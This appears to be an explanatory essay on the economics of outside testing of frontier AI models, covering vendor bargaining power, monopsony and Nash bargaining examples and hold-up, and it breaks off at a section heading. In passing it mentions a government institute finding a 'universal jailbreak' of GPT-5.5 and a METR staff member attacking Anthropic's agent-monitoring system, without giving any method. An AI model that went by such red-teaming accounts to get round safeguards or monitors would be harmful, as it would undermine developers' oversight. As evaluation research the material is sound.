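# Bargaining power and hold-up between frontier AI developers and the firms that test their models

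## Who buys and who sells tests of frontier AI models

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mostly with their own staff, but they let outside organisations do part of the work. An evaluation vendor is any outside organisation that does this testing. Some of the best-known vendors are charities or government institutes that charge nothing, but in return for their skilled work they get access to a model that almost nobody else has seen.

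The trade in tests of frontier AI models is small and mostly private. Its terms still matter to outsiders because they determine what a tester may examine, for how long, and how much of the result the public can read. Bargaining power is the ability to move those terms in one's own favour. Economists have long studied it in other markets with few traders, such as car parts, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

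### What a test delivers

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an AI evaluation as an empirical assessment that establishes a model's capabilities, safety properties and risks. The developer usually receives a measurement and a report on how the testers got it. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time the task would take a human. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, scores models on a virology test.

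Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm, and it produces something like a list of weaknesses. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, red-teamed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), six hours of expert work produced a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public has only OpenAI's word for this.

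Clients who buy tests of an AI model are paying for the quality of the search for weaknesses, which is hard to judge from the results. A short list of weaknesses may mean that the model is robust or that the testers searched poorly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst failure testers find sets only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The paper compares the work to penetration testing, an older trade in which hired experts attack a company's network with its permission, then report the weaknesses they found, ranked by severity, with suggested fixes. Clients of penetration testers have the same difficulty judging the search from the report.

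Developers use outside testers partly for their skills and partly for added capacity. OpenAI brought in a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body, to look for security flaws in its agent products because the team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who between them spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

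A developer may also run tests itself because outside testers lack the computing capacity. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make its open-weight model gpt-oss by retraining it, but few organisations outside the big laboratories had the computing infrastructure to run the experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method, which it then partly changed.

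A rich developer can hire skilled people and buy more machines, but it needs an outsider for the credibility of an independent opinion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that an outside opinion on safety work was going to be "increasingly important and valuable" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The value of such an opinion depends on who insists on it. So far, developers' safety policies have mostly left them room to do without one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". The law is starting to limit that discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use qualified independent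 evaluators, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit of their compliance.

### The two sides in late 2026

Among buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest-running relationships with outside testers. Google DeepMind also uses outside testers but generally does not name them. Brundage and colleagues found Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral less consistent as of January 2026. Meta has since taken part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside these companies get out of control. METR's *Why donate?* lists the pilot among the nonprofit's main projects.

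Judging by the number of buyers, outside testing of frontier models looks like an oligopsony, a market with a few buyers who are each large enough to affect the price. For any particular unreleased model, the market is closer to a monopsony, which has only one buyer, because only the company that trained the model can give a tester access.

The sellers specialise. METR covers autonomous agents, Apollo Research covers deception by models, SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular covers cybersecurity. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards by attacking them. Transluce works on understanding model behaviour, often by examining a model's internals, and Goodfire also specialises in examining internals. AISI and CAISI are the main government testers. A developer with a specific worry may therefore find only one or two suitable vendors, and a vendor may find only a few developers whose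 models are worth its time. In the extreme case, one buyer and one seller have no close substitute for each other, which economists call a bilateral monopoly.

The best count of this market comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves at most about 166 by outside organisations, a little over two per card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is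 more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

The mapping includes only what the parties disclose, which probably distorts it in two ways. Developers sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, or omit them altogether, so there may be more outside testing than the cards show. If some payments are undisclosed, developers also fund more of that testing than the study could trace. Counting evaluations also does not measure effort, so an afternoon's benchmark and a month-long red-teaming campaign each count as one.

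Outside testers are scarce for only some kinds of test. A companion study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 third-party sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Much of this work requires only a public product, or no product at all. The bottleneck arises when testers need something the developer can refuse to provide, such as early access, a version without safeguards, or the model's written reasoning.

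The 68% figure also matters for bargaining. A party's outside option is what it gets if a deal fails. For a developer, that usually means testing in-house, which it already does most of the time. For a vendor, it means working for another client. The surplus is the value the deal creates beyond what both sides could have had without it, and it is all they have to divide. If in-house tests were as good and as widely believed as a vendor's, hiring a vendor would create little surplus.

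### Paid work, unpaid work and other customers

Some testers are paid and others are not. OpenAI says it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, though some decline. It also says that pay never depends on the result. Its contracts refer to the tester as the "Supplier". The commercial testing firms (Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs) are the clearest examples of testers working under paid contracts. SecureBio and Apollo Research have also tested OpenAI's models, so they were offered compensation too, but OpenAI does not say which assessors accepted, and developers rarely publish fees.

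METR is the leading example of a tester that works unpaid in return for access. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter and bill the use of a model), and OpenAI counts such credits as compensation. A tally of who funds whom would therefore depend on whether it treated free tokens as payment. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder conceded some time ago that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access and donations from individual employees of AI companies as examples. METR accepted such donations within limits at the time, but now refuses them.

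AISI and CAISI also test models in exchange for access rather than fees. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers' money, but the GPT-5.5 episode suggests that a secure budget does not get a tester access to the final configuration.

Testing firms can also sell their skills and tools to other customers. Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a project inside OpenAI, also advertises a monitoring product, Watcher, on its website. Transluce offers Docent, software for analysing what AI agents did and why. METR has a small paid contract to advise the European AI Office. Income from governments and ordinary businesses improves a vendor's outside option, since losing one developer no longer means losing all its income. But it probably doesn't end the vendor's dependence on developers, because these customers partly want experience with the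 newest models, which only developers can provide.

### What a vendor builds, and who else can use it

How much a vendor loses when a client leaves depends largon how much of its work for that client it can reuse. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that for each evaluation of an unreleased model, staff make a secret copy of their software that only people on that project can open. They also give the model an animal codename and bar everyone else from seeing its output. METR can't reuse any of this for the next client. But the underlying agent software is public, and METR uses the same analysis code and security controls for every project. Those controls helped it get a SOC 2 certification, a standard attestation that a firm protects its data.

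Other things a vendor builds lose most of their value outside its relationship with one developer. Testers often work through a private or unfinished interface, and Brundage and colleagues list the problems that arise there: bugs that appear only after hours of running, very large models that time out, and new reasoning settings that break old assumptions. Adapters written to handle one developer's quirks are of little use with another's, and the same is true of prompting methods that testers have tuned to one model by trial and error.

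A developer's own vetting of a tester's staff clears them to work only with that developer, whereas a government security clearance is useful with more than one client. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a government clearance can be necessary for work with classified data on weapons.

The most specific asset may be knowledge of a developer's internal tools, staff and habits. Testers gain it especially through embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal material. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues expect this familiarity to speed up the investigation of later incidents, though it helps only at the company where the testers gained it.

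Testers can reuse a good task suite on any developer's model, whether it consists of biology questions, programming tasks or a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. But if a developer sees the questions, they can end up in its training data, and then a high score no longer means much. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection from developers for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two partial remedies, a benchmark with reserve prompts that can be rotated in and a test set-up in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

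Contract terms can also make an otherwise reusable asset specific to one client. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, a supplier may use what it creates during the work for research and teaching, but not commercially, and it needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The confidentiality clause does not cover material the supplier already rightfully held. A supplier can therefore take a task suite it had already finished to its next client, but it may not be able to resell one it builds on the job.

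Economists call spending that is worth more with one partner than with any other a relationship-specific investment. Once the vendor has spent the money, the asset earns more in its present use than in the next best one, and the difference is its quasi-rent. A developer could exploit this difference, a practice called hold-up, by waiting until the adapters work and the staff know its systems, then asking for a lower fee or more control over publication. The vendor might still do better by giving in than by leaving. A vendor can also hold up a developer. Apollo Research recalls in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before release, and a developer at that stage has little time to train a replacement vendor.

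A contract that covered every contingency would prevent these problems, but nobody can write one for a model that does not exist yet. Real agreements are therefore incomplete contracts, which leave some future events or decisions open. The party entitled to decide those open questions holds the residual control rights. One drastic remedy is vertical integration, which puts buyer and supplier under one owner. This ends disputes over terms, but the testing firm would lose the independence that made it worth hiring.

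Buyers and sellers are both scarce in this market, so their numbers alone do not show which side has more bargaining power. A vendor that falls out with one developer has only a handful of comparable clients left, all of which can test in-house, which suggests that vendors are weak. But few organisations can do the work well, and this suggests that vendors have leverage over a developer that needs a credible outside verdict on deception or biological risk before a launch.

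## How few buyers and few sellers settle a price

The theory of bargaining between two parties is a better guide to the price of a contract between a frontier developer and an evaluation vendor than the formula economists use to derive a price from the number of buyers. That formula describes a large buyer, typically an employer, facing many small sellers, and it fits this trade badly because the vendor can also refuse and bargain. The answers from bargaining theory, however, depend on details that outsiders rarely see.

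### One buyer and many small sellers

Suppose a single developer hires freelance red-teamers by the day and pays them all the same rate. Ten people will work for 100 a day, but an eleventh will work only for 105. Hiring the eleventh would add 155 a day to the developer's costs, which is 105 for that person plus 5 more for each of the other ten. The developer will therefore stop at ten unless the eleventh person's work is worth at least 155 a day, about one and a half times what that person would earn.

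The size of this gap depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity on offer grows when pay rises by 1%. In the example a 5% rise brings in 10% more people, so e is 2. More generally, a buyer who takes a quantity L at a price w spends wL. One more unit costs w, plus the price increase it causes (w′) on each of the L units. The buyer keeps buying until the value of the last unit, v, has fallen to that extra cost, so that v = w + w′L. Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by w gives

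(v − w) / w = w′L / w = 1/e

When the elasticity of supply, e, is 2, the last seller's work is worth 50% more to the buyer than the seller is paid. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* (Boal and Ransom, 2002) gives the example of an elasticity of 5, where the gap is 20%. If all sellers would leave at the slightest pay cut, e is infinite and the gap disappears.

When there are several buyers, each bears only part of the cost of driving up the price, because its rivals pay the higher price too. Suppose each buyer chooses a quantity and takes the others' quantities as given. For a buyer with a share s of the market, the gap between what the last unit is worth to it and the price is then s/e of the price, where e is the elasticity of supply. With three equal buyers and an elasticity of 2, each gap is one-third divided by 2, or about 17%. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu,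 2024) shows that the average gap, weighted by the buyers' size, is the sum of their squared shares divided by e. If the three buyers instead had 60%, 20% and 20% of the market, the average gap would be 22%, so even in this theory the gap depends on the buyers' shares as well as their number.

The formula depends on the buyer paying every seller the same price. A developer that negotiates separately with Irregular and Gray Swan can pay one more without raising the other's fee, so it has no reason to limit its purchases to keep the price down. The formula also depends on buyers competing through the quantities they buy. Azar and Marinescu point out that if buyers instead compete by naming prices to identical sellers, two buyers are enough to remove the gap, since each would slightly outbid the other until the price reached the full value of the work. With three buyers, the gap could therefore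 be 17% or zero, depending on how they are assumed to compete.

The most important difference is the number of sellers. A freelancer who is one of hundreds can only take or leave the posted rate, while a vendor that is one of two organisations able to test a model for deception can propose its own price. Hemphill and Rose (2018), in *Mergers that Harm Sellers*, distinguish classical monopsony power from bargaining leverage in antitrust law, and argue that sellers who lose competition among their buyers should not have to show that the quantity traded fell. If two frontier developers merged, for instance, vendors' fees might drop while the number of assessments stayed the same.

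The formula is still useful for wages, but even there the number of employers can be a poor guide to their power. Boal and Ransom report that American coal companies in the early twentieth century were often the only employer in town, yet could probably push wages down by only about 5% because miners moved. Their earlier survey, *Monopsony in the Labor Market* (1997), concludes that monopsony power from small numbers of employers is "probably rare but occasionally large".

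### One buyer and one seller

Suppose that an outside assessment of a new model is worth 10 to developer A, in arbitrary units of value. If the talks fail, A will test the model in-house, which is worth 4 to it. The vendor must give up another job worth 2 to do the assessment, and has no other costs. A will pay at most 6, and the vendor will accept no less than 2. The deal creates a surplus of 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and at any price between 2 and 6 both parties do at least as well as they would without a deal.

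For a long time most economists thought that theory could go no further than this range, and that the rest depended on a vague "bargaining ability". The mathematician John Nash proposed a definite answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, names monopoly against monopsony as one of the situations he has in mind. He assumes that the two parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then sets down some conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

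- The parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal would make both of them better off.
- If their positions are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- If some deals that they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

Nash also treats the scale on which each party measures its satisfaction as arbitrary, so changing the scale cannot change the deal. He proved that only one rule satisfies all of these conditions. It selects the deal that gives the largest product when the two parties' gains over having no deal are multiplied together.

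At a price of 3, A gains 3 (it gets 10, pays 3 and gives up in-house testing worth 4) and the vendor gains 1, so the product is 3. At a price of 5 the gains are reversed and the product is again 3. At a price of 4 both gain 2, the product is 4, and no other price does better. If V is the value of the assessment to the developer, a is the developer's outside option and b is the vendor's, the price is

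p = (V − a + b) / 2

which here is (10 − 4 + 2) / 2 = 4. Improving either party's outside option by one unit moves the price half a unit in that party's favour.

The equal split comes from Nash's assumption that both parties are equally skilled at bargaining. If we relax that assumption and the vendor gets only a quarter of the surplus, the price is 3. But there are reasons to expect a nearly equal split even between parties who care nothing for fairness. In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, bargainers choose how tough to be, and being tougher makes a breakdown in talks more likely. The party with the bigger share has less reason to be tough because it loses more if talks break down.

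Splitting the surplus equally also requires something the parties can divide finely, usually money. Nash's paper includes a case without money, in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but each number is on its owner's private scale, so the two gains can't be compared. METR and the government institutes are in a similar position when they test a model in return for access. The product rule still applies, but the parties have to build their deal from things they can't divide finely, such as another week with the model or the right to publish a finding, and they can't use a fee to make up the difference.

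### Patience and outside options

Nash's rule leaves out how the parties negotiate. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what would happen if they took turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and later ones based on it.

Two parties have 100 to divide. One makes an offer, and the other accepts it or waits one round and makes a counter-offer. A sum received next round is worth only a fraction d of the same sum today. Suppose whoever makes the offer can keep an amount x. A party that refuses makes the next offer and keeps x then, which is worth dx now. The current offer therefore has to leave that party exactly dx, so 100 − x = dx and x = 100 / (1 + d). If d is 0.9, the party that goes first keeps about 52.6. If offers follow each other quickly, d is close to 1 and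 the split is almost equal. Rational parties who know all this agree on the first offer, because both can work out what would follow a refusal.

The more impatient party gets less. When offers follow each other quickly, the parties' shares are inversely proportional to the rates at which they discount the future, so a vendor that discounts three times as fast as the developer gets a quarter of whatever they are dividing. A vendor that can't make its payroll without the contract is the more impatient party. A developer three weeks from a launch may be more impatient than the vendor, and in that case the vendor gets the larger share.

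The surplus the parties divide depends on why they settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish between settling because delay hurts both sides and settling because the talks might collapse. Both reasons lead to Nash's rule when offers follow one another quickly, but the parties measure their gains from different starting points. If the danger is collapse, they measure from what they would have without a deal, which is in-house testing worth 4 for A and another job worth 2 for the vendor. They split the remaining surplus of 4 equally, so the vendor gets 2 more than its other job is worth, and the price is 4.

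If delay is the only danger and nobody earns anything during the talks, the parties split the full 10 equally and the price is 5. A would get only 4 by walking out and the vendor only 2, so neither can credibly threaten to leave. In this version, an outside option affects the price only when it is worth more than the share its owner would get anyway. If in-house testing were worth 7 to A, for example, A would insist on keeping 7 and the price would fall to 3.

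What each party earns during the talks can also matter. A developer usually tests its models in-house whether or not it hires anyone. If A is already getting the 4 from in-house testing during the talks, an outside assessment adds only 6, and a vendor whose staff sit idle will get half of that, or 3. If the staff can do other work worth 2 while they wait, the price is 4 again.

So the same facts about A and the vendor support prices of 3, 4 or 5. A price of 4 seems the most reasonable for tests tied to a launch, because the launch date can end the talks and leave each party with its alternative. It would be less reasonable for a long-term research partnership with no deadline.

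Laboratory experiments have not settled which version describes people better. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, complain that economists have often "naively treated" outside options as the point from which gains are measured. Their experiment supported the prediction that an option matters only if its owner would actually take it. But Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied patience, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first, and found that the theory's predictions largely failed. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and many pairs wasted part of what they had to divide. Still, differences in the theory's predictions across set-ups were correlated with differences in behaviour, which is some reason to trust the model more about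 the direction of a price change than about the price itself.

The value of being able to walk out also depends on when a party can do it. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compares a bazaar, where only the party that has just received an offer can leave, with a market where the party that made the offer can also leave once the other refuses it. In theory, the first party to make an offer does much better in the second kind of market, because the other can no longer gain by threatening to delay. A developer would have that advantage if it could credibly threaten to test in-house should its offer be refused.

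### A second developer or a second vendor

A second developer, B, values an assessment at 9 and has the same in-house option worth 4, so it will pay at most 5. If the vendor has only one qualified team, it can serve only one of them, and it can threaten to sell to B for 5 instead. A will pay at most 6, which leaves 1 unit of surplus to bargain over, and an equal split gives a price of 5.5. A still gets the assessment, but its gain falls from 2 to 0.5.

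If the vendor has two teams, and each could otherwise do a job worth 2, A still pays 4 after B arrives. The vendor can't threaten to work for B instead of A, because it is going to work for B anyway. B pays (9 − 4 + 2) / 2 = 3.5.

Adding a vendor has a much larger effect. If two identical vendors are idle and A needs only one, they will undercut each other until the price reaches 2, the value of the next job. A then keeps 8, and the winning vendor is no better off than the losing one.

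The last case again has one developer and one vendor, but regulators or customers believe only an outside test, so in-house testing is worth 1 to A. The surplus grows to 7 and the price rises to 5.5, although no one has entered or left the market.

| Situation | A's outside option | Vendor's outside option | Price A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one vendor | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Two developers, vendor can serve only one | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
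| Two developers, vendor can serve both | 4 | 2 | 4 (B pays 3.5) |
| One developer, two idle vendors | 8 (hiring the other vendor at 2) | 2 | 2 |
| One developer, one vendor, only an outside test is credible | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |

With a single developer in the market, the price can be 2, 4 or 5.5. With two developers, developer A pays 4 or 5.5. The number of buyers is therefore a poor guide to the price. It is more useful to know whether the vendor has a spare team and whether the developer could replace the vendor with another one or with its own staff.

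The figure of 5.5 for a vendor with a single team is somewhat high, because it assumes that B has already offered its full 5. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the price for one seller and two buyers depends on the bargaining procedure. In one procedure, the seller announces a price to both buyers, who can then make competing counter-offers. With A and B as the buyers, the price is about 5, just enough to beat B. In another, the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can hang up to call the other. The price is then about 4, as if B did not exist, because a vendor that called B would have to start bargaining again and expect only 3.5. A busy vendor would therefore gain from having its clients bid openly against each other, which is difficult if every negotiation is confidential.

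The example also suggests that vendors may have little reason to grow. The vendor earns 5.5 with one team and 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 with two. The second team therefore adds 2, the same as it would earn on an ordinary job. Assessing B's model creates a surplus of 3, but the developers get all of it, since B gains 1.5 and A pays 1.5 less. This vendor will not train a second team for frontier work if the training costs anything and brings no other benefit, such as reputation. A developer that wanted more capacity in the market might have to pay for the training.

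The effect of an outside-testing requirement on price depends on how many suitable vendors are available. The requirement makes in-house testing a worse substitute, which raises the price from 4 to 5.5 if there is only one suitable vendor. If there are two idle vendors, the price stays at 2, because A can still hire either of them for that amount however little its own tests are worth. The Illinois audit requirement may therefore greatly strengthen the bargaining position of vendors with rare skills, but do little for firms offering audits that many others can do.

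### Evidence from drug wholesaling

Fees for testing AI models are mostly secret, so evidence for these ideas has to come from other markets. Economists have studied whether large buyers get lower prices from suppliers, an effect John Kenneth Galbraith called countervailing power. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) studies a market in which a buyer's size can be separated from its ability to switch suppliers.

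Ellison and Snyder's data cover virtually all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996. The data include 132 drugs, each available in an average of 17 forms, such as a bottle of a hundred 150 mg tablets. For each form, manufacturer and month, they compared the average wholesale price paid by chain drugstores with the price paid by independents (firms with three stores or fewer). This gave more than 107,000 comparisons, each for the same item in the same month, so differences in what the two groups buy don't distort the result.

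Drugstores large and small have to fill the prescriptions customers bring in. While a drug is under patent, they have no substitute for it and effectively face a monopolist. Once the patent has expired and several manufacturers make generic copies, a drugstore can choose among those manufacturers. If size alone brought discounts, large chains should have paid less than small drugstores for patented drugs too.

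Drugstore chains paid 0.2% more than independent drugstores for patented antibiotics, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They paid 0.3% less for branded drugs whose patents had expired and 1.7% less for generics with a single manufacturer, though the evidence for the last discount is weak. They got no clear discount on drugs that several manufacturers sold. Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition among those manufacturers already gave small buyers the lowest price.

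Hospitals got bigger discounts than drugstores. A hospital can have its doctors prescribe from a list of approved drugs, so it can threaten to drop even a patented drug if another one treats the same infections. Hospitals paid about 8% less than drugstores for patented antibiotics and about 15% less for generics. For branded drugs with generic competitors, they paid about 28% less (Ellison and Snyder give 33%, which is a difference in logarithms).

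Hospitals might have got these discounts for some other reason, such as their size, which the data do not include. But hospitals paid clearly less than drugstore chains, even though the largest drugstore chain ran more than 6,200 stores when the paper appeared and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. The prices also leave out secret rebates, which drugstores rarely got and hospitals got more often, so the hospitals' real advantage was probably larger than the measured one.

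Ellison and Snyder cite similar findings from other markets. A British inquiry into groceries found that large retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, where they can change supplier freely, but not on the suppliers' own brands. Alan Sorensen found that large insurers got small discounts on hospital services in Connecticut, and that insurers that could steer patients to cheaper hospitals got bigger ones.

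For a frontier developer, the equivalent of the hospital's list is a second vendor it would actually use. A developer that needs a biological-risk test and considers only SecureBio credible is like the buyer of a patented drug, and its size may not get it a lower fee or better terms. It would do better to help a second organisation become credible.

The comparison has limits. Drug manufacturers can nearly always make more, so the study can't show what happens when a seller has to turn a client away. Drugstores can't make their own antibiotics, whereas developers run most of their own tests. A manufacturer that loses one chain still has thousands of other customers, but a testing vendor that loses one of four or five developers loses a large part of its market. A buyer's size may well matter more in testing than it did in antibiotics for this reason.

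### Objections to the bargaining model

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of reasonable conditions also leads to a unique settlement, which sometimes differs from Nash's. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the running example, either party could gain at most 4, so each gets half of that and the price is again 4. The two rules can give different settlements when the parties bargain over things that they can't convert into money at a fixed rate, such as publication rights. The choice of rule therefore matters for unpaid vendors, and theory alone doesn't determine which one to use.

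People also don't always follow Nash's conditions. In an experiment by Hey and Suckling (2006), pairs had to agree on one of three alternatives. One favoured the first player, one favoured the second, and the third looked like a sensible compromise but is ruled out by Nash's conditions. Pairs agreed on the compromise rather often. A developer and a vendor that want to work together again may well do the same.

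The model is also much less useful with three parties. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a version in which three players take turns proposing a division and all must agree. Unless the players are very impatient, any division can be the outcome, depending on what each expects the others to do. If a government institute with a veto joins the talks between a developer and a vendor, the theory no longer predicts a single price.

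The most serious objection is that Nash assumes full knowledge. In the running example the vendor would have to know that an assessment is worth 10 to A and that in-house testing is worth 4. A has an incentive to exaggerate how good its own tests are. If in-house testing is worth 1 and A convinces the vendor that it is worth 4, A pays 4 instead of 5.5. System cards give vendors some idea of what a developer's tests cover, but not of how much the developer's board or its regulators trust those tests.

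Private information can also prevent deals that would benefit both parties. Suppose the vendor knows that A's in-house testing is worth either 4 or 1, but not which, and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it asks for 6 (or slightly less), A accepts in both cases. If it asks for 9, A accepts only if its own tests are worth 1, and otherwise the vendor takes the job worth 2. The vendor expects to earn more by asking for 9 if it thinks the chance that A's tests are worth 1 is above 4 in 7. But if they are worth 4, A refuses and a surplus of 4 is lost.

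A better procedure can reduce such losses only so far. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when it is uncertain whether a deal is worth doing. They proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if both parties must join willingly and neither can gain by misrepresenting its valuation. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that when valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best procedure leads to a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. About 44% of worthwhile trades then fall through, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total gains.

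Private information may also explain why real negotiations take so long, when fully informed parties should agree at once. Delay hurts a strong party less than a weak one, so a party can show its strength by waiting. A developer with good in-house tests and no launch planned soon can leave a vendor's proposal unanswered for a month, while one that needs outside test results before a launch probably can't. A month of silence therefore gives the vendor some evidence that the developer has a strong outside option, and the vendor may have to lower its price.

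## General Motors and Fisher Body: the hold-up problem

The earlier price calculations assume that the vendor already has everything it needs for the job. Often it must first build adapters or learn a developer's systems, which exposes it to hold-up. Economists' favourite example of hold-up is a dispute in the 1920s between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, a company that made bodies for GM's cars. Much of the usual account is wrong, but the theory does not depend on it, and the disagreement over what happened shows how hard it is to distinguish hold-up from ordinary hard bargaining.

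### An investment that pays for both sides but not for the vendor

In the running example, developer A pays 4 for an assessment worth 10 to it, given outside options of 4 for A and 2 for the vendor. Suppose the vendor can also build tooling for A's private interface at a cost of 3. The tooling would raise the assessment's value to A from 10 to 15 but would be useless anywhere else.

Spending 3 to create 5 makes the two parties 2 better off together. But when they settle the price, the vendor has already spent the 3 and can't recover it by walking away. Neither outside option has changed, so the price is (15 − 4 + 2) / 2 = 6.5. The vendor has spent 3 to earn an extra 2.5. If it expects this, it won't build the tooling, and the two parties together lose the gain of 2.

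Economists call this underinvestment. A vendor that gets half the surplus keeps half of any value it adds, so it will build something useless elsewhere only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. It would need more than 60% of the surplus to justify this particular tooling.

A binding contract signed before the work began would solve the problem. The parties would then have 15 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 6 to divide, and the price would be 8, which covers the tooling (3), the job the vendor gives up (2) and half the surplus (3). Hold-up lowers the price to 6.5, so A in effect avoids paying its half of the tooling (1.5). Without a binding price, A can get the same result as the contract by paying that 1.5 in advance.

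The vendor will also build the tooling if it is useful enough to someone else. If the tooling raises the value of the vendor's other job from 2 to 4, the price is (15 − 4 + 4) / 2 = 7.5, and the extra 3.5 covers the cost. The vendor can get this price without taking the other job, as long as A believes that it could take it.

| Tooling | Price A pays for the assessment | Vendor's net gain from tooling | A's net gain from tooling |
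|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Useless elsewhere, vendor pays the full 3 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Useful elsewhere, vendor pays the full 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Useless elsewhere, A pays 1.5 in advance | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless elsewhere, binding price agreed first | 8 | 1 | 1 |

### Quasi-rents and the kinds of specific asset

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), the article that made hold-up famous, explains the idea with a printing press. The press's owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and buying it costs the equivalent of $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs. Its quasi-rent is therefore 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day.

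A second publisher would pay up to $3,500 to use the press where it stands. The first publisher can therefore claim to be short of money and cut the rent almost to $3,500, and the owner will do no better by refusing. The $2,000 difference is the appropriable quasi-rent, the part the customer can take. Without a second publisher, all $3,000 would be at risk.

This differs from a monopoly profit because it can arise even when a hundred press owners competed for the contract and the price left the winner with no profit. The problem starts after the winner has installed the press, when each party becomes hard for the other to replace.

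The press owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing a breakdown and asking for more money on the day of a big story. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, usually don't.

The economist Oliver Williamson distinguished several kinds of specific asset. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* lists six, all with counterparts in AI testing.

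| Kind of specificity | Car bodies | Tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Dies that press the panels of one car model | Adapters for one developer's private interface |
| Site | A body plant next to one assembly plant | A secure room at one developer's office |
| Human | Knowledge of one carmaker's designs and staff | Knowledge of one developer's internal tools |
| Dedicated capacity | A plant that is too big without one customer's orders | Evaluators hired for one developer's programme |
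| Timing | Bodies that must arrive when the chassis are ready | Results that must arrive before a launch |
| Brand name | A reputation that depends on one carmaker's cars | A reputation that depends on access to one developer's models |

### The dispute as economists first told it

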